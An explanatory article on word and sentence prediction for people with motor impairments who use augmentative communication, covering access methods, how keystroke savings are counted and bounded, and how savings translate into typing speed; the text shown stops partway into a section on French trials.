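# Keystroke savings in text prediction for people with motor impairments, and how to evaluate AI writing assistants that work from brief cues

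## Who types slowly, and how prediction software helps

Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) means the tools and methods that supplement or replace speech, such as manual signs, letter boards and devices that speak typed text aloud. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association's guide *Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC)* distinguishes augmentative use, by someone who still has some speech, from alternative use, by someone whose speech is absent or no longer works. *Ability-based Keyboards for Augmentative and Alternative Communication* reports that an estimated 5 million Americans need AAC technology for everyday communication. Some of them also have a motor impairment, from cerebral palsy, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a disease that progressively paralyses the muscles), Parkinson's disease or a brain injury. People in this group who can read and spell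 use one finger, a stick, their eyes or a single switch to type, and most of them produce fewer than ten words a minute. Many people with a high spinal cord injury speak without difficulty but need the same equipment to write.

Software that predicts the rest of a word or sentence can reduce how much people with motor impairments have to type. Researchers have long judged it by keystroke savings, the percentage of input actions it saves compared with typing every letter. This measure works better for software that completes a word the user has begun than for newer assistants that write a whole message from two or three keywords, because those assistants also determine part of what the message says.

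### Access methods and their speeds

An access method is the physical means by which a person makes selections. A selection is any deliberate input action that counts as effort, such as pressing a key, choosing from a list or giving a command. In direct selection, the user points at an item with a finger, a stick held in the mouth or strapped to the head, a cursor that follows head movements, or the eyes. People who cannot point reliably use scanning, in which the device highlights the options one after another at a fixed interval and the user activates a switch when the right one lights up. The switch may be a button, or it may respond to a blink or a puff of air. *Optimizing Communication in Ataxia* describes how people find the switch that suits them by trial and error.

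Koester and Arthanat's *Text Entry Rate Of Access Interfaces Used By People With Physical Impairments* pooled 39 studies of people with physical impairments using equipment that anyone can buy or download. It measures entry rate in words per minute, counting every five characters, including spaces, as one word. The last column below shows how long it would take to enter "Can you bring my blue jacket tomorrow?" at each mean rate. That sentence has 38 characters, or 7.6 words. A person speaking at 125 to 185 words a minute would say it in about three seconds.

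| Access method | People measured | Mean entry rate (words a minute) | Lowest and highest | Time for the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 50 | 15.4 | 3.5–32.2 | 30 s |
| Physical keyboard | 164 | 12.5 | 1.2–48 | 37 s |
| Morse code, two switches | 1 | 12.4 | – | 37 s |
| Morse code, one switch | 1 | 4.9 | – | 1 min 33 s |
| On-screen keyboard, cursor | 52 | 4.2 | 0.6–11.8 | 1 min 48 s |
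| On-screen keyboard, scanning | 34 | 1.7 | 0.5–6.5 | 4 min 33 s |
| Brain-computer interface | 4 | 0.7 | 0.6–0.7 | 11 min 31 s |

Individual rates vary widely around the means. Koester Performance Research's *Text entry rate for people with physical disabilities* lists 177 individuals from the same literature. Their median rate is 5.6 words a minute, the most common rate is 1.5, and 17 people fall below 1. (Researchers may be more inclined to recruit people with the most severe impairments, which would lower these figures.) The eleven people who typed with a mouthstick or headstick in a companion review by Koester and Arthanat averaged 9.7 words a minute, and one of them reached 22.5. Nearly all the keyboard figures come from experienced typists copying a set text letter by letter, rather than composing as they type. Speech recognition, at the top of the table, is little use to people who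 type because others cannot understand their speech.

Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2024) report in *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* that people typing by eye gaze usually write fewer than 10 words a minute. One of their two participants with ALS typed set dialogues at 4.1 words a minute on his usual gaze keyboard. The other averaged 8.1 over six months of ordinary conversation with family and caregivers. Both participants' keyboards offered word suggestions.

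The bottom row is out of date. Casey Harrell, who has ALS, uses a brain implant that turns the signals from his attempts to speak into text. Ya Libnan's *AI helped a man with ALS speak nearly two million words* (2026) gives his average as 56 words a minute over more than 3,800 hours at home, ten times the median typist's speed. The study's accuracy figure is in the title of Constantin's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (2026). These results come from one man, and the implant required brain surgery.

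### Why one selection takes seconds

On a gaze keyboard, the user selects a key by resting their eyes on it for a set dwell time. If the dwell is too short, stray glances type unwanted characters, a problem designers call the Midas touch. *Writing with the Eyes* suggests starting with a dwell of 600 milliseconds. Cai and colleagues measured 3.5 to 5 seconds between gaze key presses in their first participant, compared with roughly half a second for people without disabilities typing on a phone. A 600-millisecond dwell would account for at most about a sixth of the time between that participant's key presses. The rest presumably goes on finding the key, moving the eyes to it and holding them still.

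The keyboard's design also affects typing speed. In *Multimodal Appearance-based Gaze-Controlled Virtual Keyboard*, Meena and Salvi (2025) tested their own on-screen keyboard with twenty non-disabled people, who typed 12.6 letters a minute with an eye tracker and only 18.3 with an ordinary mouse, so eye control alone cannot explain the slow typing.

Scanning is slower still. Suppose a device highlights each row of a letter grid for one second, then each letter in the chosen row for one second. A letter in the third row and fourth column takes 3 + 4 = 7 seconds and two switch presses. A word of five such letters takes 35 seconds, a rate of 1.7 words a minute, which happens to equal the mean in the table. Some systems require more actions per letter. The blink-operated keyboard in *Text Typing Using Blink-to-Alphabet Tree for Patients with Neuro-Locomotor Disabilities* (Lee and Lee, 2025) requires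 three to nine blinks for each one.

Prediction increases how much text each selection yields, but not input bandwidth, the amount of information a user can give a system per unit of time. The AAC field calls such techniques rate enhancement. The gains have been modest. Kristensson, Lilley and colleagues (2020), in *A Design Engineering Approach for Quantitatively Exploring Context-Aware Sentence Retrieval*, give 8 to 10 words a minute for direct selection without rate enhancement and up to 12 to 18 with it.

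### Four kinds of aid

Most prediction software now uses a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text how likely each word or letter is to come next. The older kind, the n-gram model, uses counts of short word sequences and looks back about four words at most. After "bring my" it might rank "own", "phone" and "bag" highest, because those words often followed in the text it learned from. A large language model is a neural network trained on far more text, and it can use hundreds of preceding words, including the other person's last message. If that message was "It'll be freezing at the match", the model ranks "jacket" higher after "bring my".

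Take the user who wants to say "Can you bring my blue jacket tomorrow?" Letter by letter, that is 38 selections.

With word completion and next-word prediction, a short list of words sits near the keyboard and changes after every selection. To write "Can you bring my blue jacket tomorrow?", the user types *c* and picks "can", picks "you", types *b* and picks "bring", then picks "my". "Blue" and "jacket" might each need two letters and a pick, and "tomorrow" three letters and a pick. With the question mark, that comes to 17 selections, and nearly all of them involve looking at the list. Most devices put the list in a fixed row above the keys, away from where a slow typist is looking. GenieTalk, a prototype described in *‘What I Think about When I Type about Talking’*, instead shows each word beside the letter the user would press next.

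Retrieving stored sentences works only if the user has said something similar before. The user types *ja*, the device shows earlier sentences containing a word that begins with those letters, and the user picks the one about the blue jacket, making three selections in all. But the stored sentence may end in "tonight" when the user means another time. On many devices, editing it is so much work that people either speak it as it stands, because it is good enough, or start again. GenieTalk lets the user keep the sentence as far as "jacket" and type a new ending.

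Abbreviation expansion long relied on codes that the user had set up in advance. SpeakFaster, built by Cai and colleagues, accepts the initials of any sentence of up to ten words. For example, the user types *cybmbjt*, and a large language model uses those letters and the preceding conversation to suggest five full sentences. If one is right, the user picks it and has finished in eight selections. If the closest is "Can you bring my black jacket tomorrow?" and only "black" is wrong, they select that word and choose another beginning with *b*. If nothing is close, they spell out a word, such as *jacket*, and the model suggests new sentences. In simulation, initials alone were enough for about two thirds of the test sentences, and for about half as many when the model did not have the conversation.

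In drafting, the user gives a cue, a brief input such as keywords or a short instruction, and the system composes a longer text from it. From *jacket tomorrow* it might produce "Hi! When you come over tomorrow, could you please bring my jacket? Thank you!" The system added the greeting, the thanks and the mention of a visit. It also left out the word "blue", which was in the message the user had in mind and matters if there are two jackets. The cue took 15 selections, and accepting the draft took one more. It is no longer obvious whether to compare those 16 selections with the 38 characters of the intended message or with the longer draft.

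Word prediction, retrieval and abbreviation expansion all aim to reproduce a text that the user already has in mind, so an evaluator who knows that text can check whether the system produced it and measure the effort it took. A draft contains wording or content that the user did not enter, and the user may have no exact sentence in mind to check it against. This distinction depends on the aim rather than the technology, since one large language model could expand initials or write drafts. Users sometimes blur it, for example when they speak a stored sentence that is good enough but not worded as they would have chosen. Cai and colleagues draw a similar contrast when they compare SpeakFaster, which expands initials, with KWickChat, an earlier system that turns a few keywords into full replies. Initials give the user finer control over the exact sentence.

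### From coded phrases to language models

The earliest electrical aids did not predict text. *A journey through early augmentative communication and computer access* (Vanderheiden, 2002) traces them to 1960, when Reg Maling, a volunteer visitor at an English hospital for paralysed people, built a device that let patients work a typewriter by sipping and puffing on a tube. Prediction arrived with the ANTIC, a scanning aid from a group at Tufts University in Massachusetts. It used a very small language model to rearrange its letters so that the most probable next one came up sooner.

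Other designers in the 1970s and early 1980s built devices around whole words and phrases. Users of one version of the Handivoice, a portable talking aid from 1978, entered number codes. Minspeak replaced the numbers with short sequences of pictures, which were easier to remember. Stored phrases were fast when they matched what the user wanted to say. Kristensson and colleagues mention research systems that reached 64 words a minute in particular circumstances, but these never became practical products. Users had to predict which phrases they would need and remember where they had put them, and single words became the main unit that devices stored.

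In the 1990s McCoy described COMPANSION, a University of Delaware project that expanded telegraphic input into full sentences, mainly by working from the meanings of the words. Large language models have widened the range of inputs and topics such a system can handle. Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026), in *It's Complicated*, call predictions of several words or whole sentences "big swing" predictions. They see the most potential benefit on interfaces where each choice takes several switch presses, but warn that correcting a wrong one can take more effort than the prediction saved.

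A team at Rutgers has built ChatBCI-Assist, which pairs a non-surgical brain-computer interface with a language model adapted to the messages people with ALS want to send. According to Łysoń (2026), in *Pisanie myślami przyspieszyło bez operacji. Naukowcy pokazali potencjał AI*, the system is meant to reduce the number of choices per message, not to read brain activity more precisely. Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues (2025), in *I, Robot?*, trained a model on seven months of the lead author's messages, and he used it as his main AAC device for three months. The suggestions often sounded like him, but sometimes included private details that were inappropriate for the people he was talking to. He types on a full keyboard and has only a minor motor disability, so his experience is better evidence about voice and privacy than about effort.

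SpeakFaster needed an internet connection and sixteen of Google's specialised AI chips to run its models, a heavy requirement for something a person depends on to talk. Keith Vertanen's group at Michigan Tech is designing open-source interfaces that run on the user's own device (Perkins, 2026, *Lab Pioneers New Frontiers for Computer-assisted Accessibility*).

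## Counting the keystrokes saved

The formula for keystroke savings (KS), with each selection counted as one key, is:

KS = (keys without prediction − keys with prediction) / keys without prediction × 100%

A user who wants a speech device to say "do you enjoy cooking" must press 21 keys to enter it letter by letter, counting 17 letters, three spaces and the speak key, which sends the finished sentence to the device's voice. In *Word Prediction and Communication Rate in AAC*, Trnka, McCaw and colleagues show a prediction list that appears once the user has typed the *c* in "cooking". It offers "cooking", "camping", "classical", "comedy" and "college", each with its own function key. The user has pressed 14 keys by then. Choosing "cooking" and pressing the speak key brings the total to 16, a saving of (21 − 16) / 21, or 24%.

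### Rules that move the figure

An evaluator has to settle several rules before counting. In the table below, the user always types the sentence in full through the *c* and then selects "cooking" from the list. Only the counting rules change, except in the last two rows, where the user also makes a mistake.

| What the evaluator counts | Keys without prediction | Keys with prediction | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
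| Letters, spaces and the speak key | 21 | 16 | 24% |
| Letters and spaces only | 20 | 15 | 25% |
| Also a Shift press for the capital D, and a question mark | 23 | 18 | 22% |
| The same, where the user must delete the automatic space before the question mark | 23 | 19 | 17% |
| First row, but the user picks "camping" by mistake and one backspace undoes the pick | 21 | 18 | 14% |
| First row, same mistake, but each backspace deletes one character | 21 | 24 | −14% |

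Trnka and McCoy (2008), in *Evaluating Word Prediction*, point out that researchers may settle such rules without saying so, which makes their published figures hard to compare. Their own rules suit conversation. They strip the punctuation around words, because someone who finds each keystroke difficult is unlikely to type a comma that nobody will hear. They count a capital as a single key, because many AAC users avoid capitals. They also count the speak key, because real users have to press it, although prediction lists never include the end of a sentence and counting the key lowered savings by 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points in their pilot tests. An evaluator whose participants write job applications would probably count punctuation.

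Adding a space automatically after a picked word saves one keystroke per pick. In *Augmented and alternative NLP techniques for augmentative and alternative communication*, Copestake calculates a 50% saving when the user picks "table" after typing *t* and *a*, because this takes three selections instead of six (five letters and a space). If the user had to add the space by hand, the saving would be 33%.

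Backspacing complicates the count. Microsoft Word shows a single completion inside the line, and a user may accept it and then edit its ending. A user who has typed *e* and wants "enjoy" can accept "enjoyed" and delete two letters with three keystrokes, while typing the remaining letters takes four. Because accepting a wrong prediction can save keystrokes, the evaluator has to search for the shortest sequence. Trnka and McCoy prefer an interface where one backspace undoes the whole accepted prediction, partly because the minimum number of keystrokes is then easy to find.

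Selecting a word from a prediction list can take more keystrokes than the prediction saves. MacKenzie's (2002) *KSPC (Keystrokes per Character) as a Characteristic of Text Entry Techniques* measures the keystrokes used per character instead of the keystrokes saved. If each character takes one keystroke without prediction, savings equal 1 − KSPC, so a KSPC of 0.55 is a saving of 45%. MacKenzie calculated KSPC for a list that appears after the first letter and ranks words by their frequency in English. In one design, the user taps the wanted word. In the other, they press a NEXT key until they reach it and then select it. "Vegetable" is third in the list after the user types *veg*, so tapping takes four keystrokes in total and stepping takes six, compared with ten for typing the word and a space. "Active" is fourth after *acti*, so stepping would take eight keystrokes in total, one more than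 typing the word and a space, and the user would do better to ignore the list.

| Words in the list | Savings when the user taps the word | Savings when the user steps down the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 26% |
| 2 | 35% | 29% |
| 5 | 45% | 25% |
| 10 | 50% | 19% |

When people type by tapping, a longer prediction list always saves more keystrokes in theory, though each added prediction saves less. In *The Impact of Number of Predictions on User Performance*, Adhikary, Isom and Vertanen (2022) tested 160 people recruited online, who selected each key by holding the mouse pointer over it for one second. Each person had between two and nine slots above the keys, one of which showed the letters typed so far. In practice, keystroke savings were 32% with two slots, 45% with three and 51% with six, but did not rise further with more slots. Entry rate did not differ reliably between the groups.

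### The simulated perfect user

Most published savings do not come from people at all. Researchers write a program that works through a set of test sentences as an ideal user would:

1. Before the first letter of a word, the program fetches the prediction list.
2. If the word is on the list, the program picks it, which costs one key and adds the word and a space.
3. If not, the program types the word's next letter, fetches the new list and goes back to step 2.
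4. If the word never appears, the program has typed it in full by the end and adds the space itself.
5. At the end of the sentence it presses the speak key.

Suppose the list holds five words. "Do" is not on the list at first but appears after the user types *d*, so it takes two keys. "You" is on the list right after "do" and takes one key. "Enjoy" and "cooking" take two keys each, one for the first letter and one to pick the word. With the speak key, the total is 8 keys instead of 21, a saving of 62%. The person in the opening example used the list once and saved 24% on the same sentence.

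The keystrokes people save in practice (actual savings) fall short of what a flawless user would save (potential savings). Trnka, McCaw and colleagues measured both with 28 adults without motor impairments, who copied telephone conversations on a touchscreen keyboard that ignored input for 1.5 seconds after each key. With a language model choosing the words, they saved 52.1% of keystrokes out of a possible 55.6%. With a crude predictor, which listed recently used words and filled the remaining places alphabetically, they saved 19.8% out of a possible 25.5%. Participants achieved a smaller share of the possible savings with the crude predictor, presumably because its list so often didn't contain the word they needed. Simulating a flawless user therefore overestimates savings more for weak predictors than for strong ones.

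Real users can come close to the perfect user, who never misses a word on the list. Copestake's system was for a person with ALS who found each movement slow, tiring and somewhat painful, and who rarely missed a listed word. Fast typists miss far more. *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing* (2026) describes a simulated phone typist designed to look at and use suggestions as rarely as people do. For people who type slowly, the perfect user gives a reasonable upper estimate of keystroke savings, but not a forecast.

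Papers differ in whether the simulated software keeps showing words after the user types another letter without choosing them, so this detail is worth checking. *Methods to integrate a language model with semantic information* (2008) removes those words to make room for new candidates. This can only raise a perfect user's savings, since the perfect user never overlooks the right word, but a person who overlooks it once must type it out. *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (Gaines and Vertanen, 2025) leaves passed-over words on the list, which gives slightly lower savings that a real user is more likely to reach.

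### The highest saving an interface allows

Savings cannot reach 100%, because the user has to select something. Trnka and McCoy compare each result with the highest saving the interface permits, which they call the theoretical limit. They find it by simulating a predictor that always lists the right word at the first opportunity. Word prediction shows a list before the user has typed any of the word, so each word takes one key. "Do you enjoy cooking" then takes four selections and the speak key, 5 keys in all, for a saving of 76%. Word completion shows the list only after the first letter, so each word takes two keys and the sentence takes 9, for a saving of 57%.

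The general case is easy to work out. In a sentence of *n* words averaging *L* letters, the *n* − 1 spaces and the speak key add up to *n*, so typing takes *n*(*L* + 1) keys. The limits are:

- word prediction: 1 − (*n* + 1) / (*n*(*L* + 1))
- word completion: 1 − (2*n* + 1) / (*n*(*L* + 1))

Both rise with longer words and longer sentences. Neither depends on the quality of the language model.

Trnka and McCoy applied the limits to Switchboard, a collection of transcribed telephone conversations, using a model that predicts each word from the two before it. With word completion and a list of five suggestions, the model saved 50.8% of keystrokes. That was 87% of the limit of about 58.5%, so a better model could have added no more than eight points. With word prediction, it saved 58.7% against a limit of 78.4%, which leaves nearly 20 points to gain.

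Some of that room may also be out of reach because a model of this kind can only list words that occurred in the text it learned from. The vocabulary limit is the saving from a predictor that lists every such word immediately and leaves the user to spell out the others. If "cooking" were missing from the vocabulary, the example would take three picks, seven letters and the speak key, or 11 keys, and the limit would drop from 76% to 48%. On Switchboard the vocabulary limit was 77.6%, less than a point below the theoretical limit, so missing words accounted for little of the model's shortfall.

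Results differed on other collections. Trnka and McCoy trained and tested the same kind of model separately on seven of them, ranging from telephone calls (Switchboard, Callhome) and university speech (Micase) to articles from the magazine *Slate*. The last column below shows the achieved saving divided by the vocabulary limit.

| Collection | Achieved | Vocabulary limit | Theoretical limit | Achieved as share of vocabulary limit |
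|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAC Email | 48.9% | 61.9% | 84.8% | 79% |
| Callhome | 43.8% | 54.6% | 81.4% | 80% |
| Charlotte | 48.3% | 65.7% | 83.7% | 74% |
| SBCSAE | 42.3% | 60.8% | 79.9% | 70% |
| Micase | 49.0% | 69.2% | 84.1% | 71% |
| Switchboard | 60.4% | 80.3% | 82.6% | 75% |
| Slate | 53.1% | 81.6% | 85.9% | 65% |

The *Slate* model's keystroke savings are four percentage points higher than the email model's. But the email model is much closer to the maximum savings possible with its vocabulary, so its developer should expand that vocabulary before trying to improve the predictions. Trnka and McCoy say that 60% savings on the emails would be extraordinary. On *Slate*, where nearly all the words are already in the vocabulary, the developer would do better to improve the predictions.

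The Switchboard row does not match the 58.7%, 77.6% and 78.4% that the same paper gives for Switchboard elsewhere, and the paper does not explain why. The theoretical limit depends only on the test sentences and the counting rules, so at least one of these must have changed between the two runs. Without the limits, a reader comparing the achieved savings, 58.7% and 60.4%, might well have concluded that the second model was better.

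The same problem affects comparisons between laboratories. Suppose two systems each save 50% on sentences like "do you enjoy cooking", but only the first adds spaces automatically. The first has a ceiling of 76% and the second 62%, because perfect prediction still leaves three spaces to type. A developer would conclude that the second system has the better language model and the worse interface, while a user would notice no difference, since the number of selections is the same. A report therefore needs both the saving and its ceiling.

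### How much prediction can save

Limits of this kind assume perfect prediction, but English is only partly predictable. In 1997 Copestake estimated how much this would limit savings, using entropy, the average number of yes-or-no questions, or bits, needed to identify the next character. An earlier study had estimated the entropy of printed English to be at most 1.75 bits per character.

Copestake's user wrote words averaging four letters, or five keys with the space. Saving half of those keys leaves 2.5 a word, enough for 1.5 letters and one menu selection. A letter carries about 4 bits and a choice from a menu of eight carries 3, so the user supplies 1.5 × 4 + 3 = 9 bits for five characters, or 1.8 bits a character. That is almost exactly the estimated information per character in English. Saving 60% leaves one letter and one selection, which carry 7 bits, or 1.4 a character, below that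 estimate. Copestake concluded that savings much above 50 to 60% were probably unrealistic for free text.

The argument is rough, as Copestake admits. The bit counts are approximate, and the savings also depend on where in a word the predictable letters fall. Copestake imagines a language of 25 equally common four-letter words that all begin ZZZ and differ only in the last letter. Three quarters of its letters are redundant, yet prediction saves only 20% because the first three letters don't narrow the list. If the distinguishing letter comes first, as in AZZZ and BZZZ, the saving is 56%.

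Researchers can also estimate the limit by having people make the predictions. Trnka and McCoy describe a 2002 study by Lesher and colleagues in which people chose the words for the prediction list with the help of an advanced language model. Their lists saved 59% of keystrokes, compared with 54% for the model alone, and one person's lists saved nearly 70% on one text. A 2006 survey found no system that saved more than 70%.

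Language models have since passed the human predictors' average, at least on simple text. Gaines and Vertanen compared models on five sets of sentences, including everyday messages written by online workers, phrases that people with ALS had recorded for later use, and presentations by one AAC user. They assumed a perfect user who had a list of five predicted words, available before the first letter. Spaces were automatic, and the text had no capitals or punctuation. An n-gram model tuned to AAC-like text saved 59.7% of keystrokes on average. The best large language model, a small version of OPT with about 330 million parameters, saved 65.2% on average after extra training on everyday dialogue, and 67.2% on the spoken-style sentences.

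The study also tested how well each model predicts single letters, which matters for interfaces that make likely letters larger or faster to select. It reports perplexity, the number of equally likely characters that would be as hard to predict as the real text. At a perplexity of 2, predicting each character is as hard on average as predicting a coin toss. The n-gram model averaged 2.54 and the best large model 2.11, or 1.34 and 1.08 bits per character. By Copestake's arithmetic, these correspond to savings of about 61% and 68%, close to the simulation results. Copestake's 1997 reasoning seems to have been sound, but the estimate it used for the predictability of English was too pessimistic for this kind of text.

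Large language models predict fragments of words, so it takes extra steps to get the probability of the next letter. After "yeste", taking the first letter of the most likely next fragments gives *r* a probability of only 0.5%, because words cut off at that point were rare in the model's training data. Gaines and Vertanen's method removes the unfinished word, has the model generate it again using any combination of fragments that begins with "yeste", and adds up the probabilities for each possible next letter. This raises the probability of *r* to 99.99%. Each prediction takes about 80 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor, compared with 0.1 milliseconds for the n-gram model, but few switch users would notice the difference.

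Bigger models did not help much. Before any extra training, a version of OPT about twenty times larger than the small model had the lowest error, but Llama 3.1, with eight billion parameters, only matched the small model. Extra training did not help on the AAC user's presentations, where the model saved 63.1% of keystrokes without it and 62.7% with it. Those sentences averaged 94 characters, more than twice the length of the spoken-style ones, and little in the training dialogues resembled them. One person's talks cannot show how AAC users in general would fare, but they are a reason to be wary of tuning a model on small talk alone.

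When savings are already this high, the rise in percentage points also understates the gain. On the spoken-style sentences, savings rose from 60.0% to 67.2%, so the share of keys left to press fell from 40.0% to 32.8%, a reduction of 18%. The same rise starting from 10% would have reduced the remaining keys by 8%. Gaines and Vertanen calculate that, with a one-second dwell and no other delays, an average sentence takes about 40 seconds without prediction, 16.0 with the n-gram model and 13.1 with the large model. Real selections take longer when there is a list to read, so these times are a lower bound.

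### Scan steps and switch clicks

Counting selections works when every selection takes about the same time and effort, as it does for someone pressing keys or dwelling on them. In scanning, prediction changes the number of switch presses and the time spent waiting for the highlight by different amounts. Ace Centre, a British charity for assistive communication, notes that every letter in a row-column grid takes two presses. The number of scan steps, or moves of the highlight, varies by letter.

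Suppose a grid has seven rows of four, running from *a b c d* in the top row to *y*, *z*, space and speak in the bottom one. The letter *c* takes four steps, *o* seven and the space ten. "Do you enjoy cooking" takes 143 steps and 42 presses. If a prediction list is added in a new row at the top, and the user picks "cooking" from its first place after selecting the *c*, the presses fall to 32, a saving of 24%, as before. The steps fall only to 125, a saving of 13%, because the highlight must now pass the list on its way to every letter. With the list at the bottom of the grid, the sentence takes 117 steps, a saving of 18%. At one second a step, prediction saves 18 of the 143 seconds with the list at the top and 26 with it at the bottom.

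MacKenzie and Felzer (2010), in *SAK*, therefore count scan steps per character, which convert directly into speed. With five characters to a word and 60 seconds to a minute:

words a minute = 12 / (scan steps per character × seconds per step)

At four steps a character and 0.8 seconds a step, a user writes 3.75 words a minute if they never miss a highlight. The 20 characters in the example take 143 steps, which at one second a step comes to about 1.7 words a minute.

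Their own keyboard puts several letters on each key and uses a dictionary to work out which word the user means. With four letter keys and a space key, a user who selects one letter each time the highlight goes round needs 41 steps and ten presses to type "computer". A user who selects several letters in a single pass and picks the word from the list early needs 14 steps and seven presses, which is 66% fewer steps and 30% fewer presses. However, the faster user makes one press for every two steps, compared with about one for every four for the slower user. They treat presses per step as a rough sign of how demanding the typing is, because steps without a press give people time to rest or think about the spelling.

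In other switch systems, one selection can take a varying number of presses. Nomon shows a small clock beside each letter and word, and the user presses the switch when the hand of the wanted clock reaches noon, repeating this until the software can identify the clock. Its designers count presses per selection. Frisch and colleagues note that adding predicted words to such a screen can increase the number of presses for each selection, so a longer list may mean more presses for every letter.

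*ColorCode* (Daly, 2022) has no letter-by-letter condition to compare with. Every key on the screen is red or blue, and the user clicks one of two switches to give the colour of the key they want. The software recolours the keys after each click, splitting the likely ones as evenly as it can, until one letter has a probability of at least 95%. A language model supplies the starting probabilities, so every letter is selected using prediction. In simulation the system needed 2.07 clicks per character, including corrections. Each click gives at most one bit, and the language model left 1.73 bits of uncertainty per character, so no two-switch scheme using that model could average fewer than 1.73 clicks per character.

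To report that result as keystroke savings, an evaluator would have to pick a baseline. ColorCode's savings are −107% compared with a keyboard that takes one press per character. They are −4% compared with a row-column grid that takes two, although ColorCode users never have to time a press. They are 56% compared with a two-switch system that treats 27 characters as equally likely, and so needs at least 4.75 clicks for each. Reporting clicks per character alongside the minimum of 1.73 avoids the choice of baseline. Neither measure includes the time a person takes to find the letter and read its new colour after each click. Daly had not yet tested the system with users.

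## Turning saved keystrokes into speed

People using word prediction have to look away from the keys to read the list, decide whether it contains the word they want and, if it does, move to it. Their average selection therefore takes longer than when they type letter by letter. Prediction speeds them up only if the selections they avoid would have taken more time than this extra work.

Suppose a text takes *N* selections without prediction, at *t*₀ seconds each. With prediction, the user makes *N* × (1 − KS) selections, at *t*₁ seconds each. Dividing the first total time by the second shows how many times faster the user becomes:

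speed ratio = (*t*₀ / *t*₁) / (1 − KS)

The user in the previous section who picked "cooking" from the list pressed 16 keys instead of 21, a saving of 24%. At two seconds a key, typing every letter takes 42 seconds. If having the list slows the user to 2.4 seconds a key, the 16 keys take 38.4 seconds, and the user is 9% faster. At 2.8 seconds a key, they take 44.8 seconds, and the user is slower despite pressing fewer keys.

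Typing speed is unchanged when *t*₁ = *t*₀ / (1 − KS). At 50% savings, this happens when each selection takes twice as long. The last two columns below show how many extra seconds each selection can take before the speed gain disappears, for a phone typist who presses a key every half second and a gaze typist who needs four seconds a key.

| Keystroke savings | Time per selection may grow by a factor of | Extra time allowed, phone typist | Extra time allowed, gaze typist |
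|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 0.06 s | 0.4 s |
| 20% | 1.25 | 0.13 s | 1.0 s |
| 30% | 1.43 | 0.21 s | 1.7 s |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.50 s | 4.0 s |
| 65% | 2.86 | 0.93 s | 7.4 s |

Researchers' estimates of how long it takes to check a short list range from about half a second to a little over one second. A phone typist who checks the list before every selection therefore needs keystroke savings of at least 50% to match their speed without prediction, while the gaze typist can type faster with savings of 20 or 25%.

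### A test with slowed typists

Trnka and colleagues measured both times in the experiment whose keystroke savings appear in the previous section. Each participant copied three conversations on different days, one without prediction, one with the crude predictor and one with the language model. Participants had little or no experience of word prediction. A 1.5-second delay after each key limited them to about eight words a minute without prediction. The list changed only when the delay ended, so they couldn't read the new predictions while waiting.

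| | No prediction | Crude predictor | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per key | 2.26 | 2.59 | 2.95 |
| Actual savings | – | 19.8% | 52.1% |
| Seconds per key at break-even | – | 2.82 | 4.72 |
| Speed ratio from the formula | – | 1.09 | 1.60 |
| Words a minute, measured | 5.15 | 5.62 | 8.17 |
| Speed ratio, measured | – | 1.09 | 1.59 |

The last digits differ because the researchers averaged each figure across participants separately. The close match is expected, since the formula is only arithmetic. The new information is that each selection took 0.33 seconds longer with the crude predictor and 0.69 seconds longer with the language model. Participants took longer to pick a word than to press a letter. They also pressed letters more slowly when a list was on the screen, and even more slowly when the list was good, presumably because they checked it more often.

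The language model's potential savings in simulation were 55.6%. An evaluator with only that figure would have expected participants to type 2.25 times as fast as without prediction, assuming each key still took 2.26 seconds. That is 11.6 words a minute, but they reached 8.17.

Prediction utilization is actual savings divided by potential savings. It was 93.6% with the language model and 78.2% with the crude predictor. In an earlier pilot with 17 people, Trnka, Yarrington and colleagues found 90.9% and 73.3% (*The Effects of Word Prediction on Communication Rate for AAC*, 2007). Some participants worked out that the crude predictor listed words they had used recently, so they checked the list only when they wanted one of those words. This lowered their utilization but spared them many useless looks, so low utilization does not necessarily mean that someone is using prediction badly. A better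 predictor can therefore offer larger savings and also give people a reason to take them.

The gain in speed depends heavily on the delay. Not counting the delay, participants spent 0.76 seconds on each key with no prediction, 1.09 seconds with the crude predictor and 1.45 seconds with the language model. If those times and the keystroke savings stayed the same at other delays, the crude predictor would have made people 13% slower with no delay and 17% faster with a four-second delay. The language model would have made them 9% faster with no delay and 82% faster with a four-second delay. This is a rough calculation, because people who type faster also use the list less, but it shows how studies with different delays can get very different results from the same software.

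Participants found typing with the language model less tiring than typing with the crude predictor or with no prediction. They also found its list of predictions less distracting than the crude predictor's, although they spent more time on it. The study's design favoured prediction in two ways. The language model was trained on other conversations from the collection that participants were copying, so it probably fitted the text better than a commercial device would fit its owner's conversation. Participants also had no practised way of typing on this keyboard that the list could disrupt.

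### Experts who lost speed

In Koester and Levine's 1996 study of fourteen people, the six with spinal cord injuries typed more slowly with prediction, while the eight without disabilities typed moderately faster. According to Trnka and colleagues, everyone typed with a head stick or a hand splint. Some had to check the prediction list after every key press, and the rest had to type two letters of each word before they began checking.

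The people with spinal cord injuries used such equipment in daily life and typed letter by letter much faster than the others, but with prediction they slowed to the novices' pace. Suppose an expert needs 1.0 second per key and a novice 1.5, that both need 1.8 seconds per key when using the prediction list, and that both save 30% of their keystrokes. The expert's speed ratio is (1.0 / 1.8) / 0.7 = 0.79, a loss of 21%. The novice's is 1.19, a gain of 19%. A study that tests people without disabilities on an unfamiliar head stick will therefore tend to overstate how much prediction helps people who already use one.

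Timing figures from general research may not fit such users either. Levine and Koester (1994), in *Validation of a keystroke-level model for a text entry system*, tested a model that predicts how much text prediction will change someone's typing speed by adding up the times of the separate actions involved. When they set those times without using the participants' own typing data, the predicted change in speed was off by 11 percentage points for people without disabilities and by 53 points for people with spinal cord injuries. With an error of 53 points, a user forecast to type 20% faster could actually type 33% slower. When they took the times from the participants' own data, the average error fell to 6 points. The second model had an advantage because it used data from the same people whose results it was predicting, but the comparison is still a strong reason to time the actual user.

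### The French trials

A hospital group at Garches, near Paris, ran larger studies of people with tetraplegia (paralysis affecting all four limbs). *Influence of the Number of Predicted Words on Text Input Speed* (Pouplin, Roche and colleagues, 2015) reviews earlier work, in which the reported effects of prediction ranged from a 71% loss of speed to a 45% gain.

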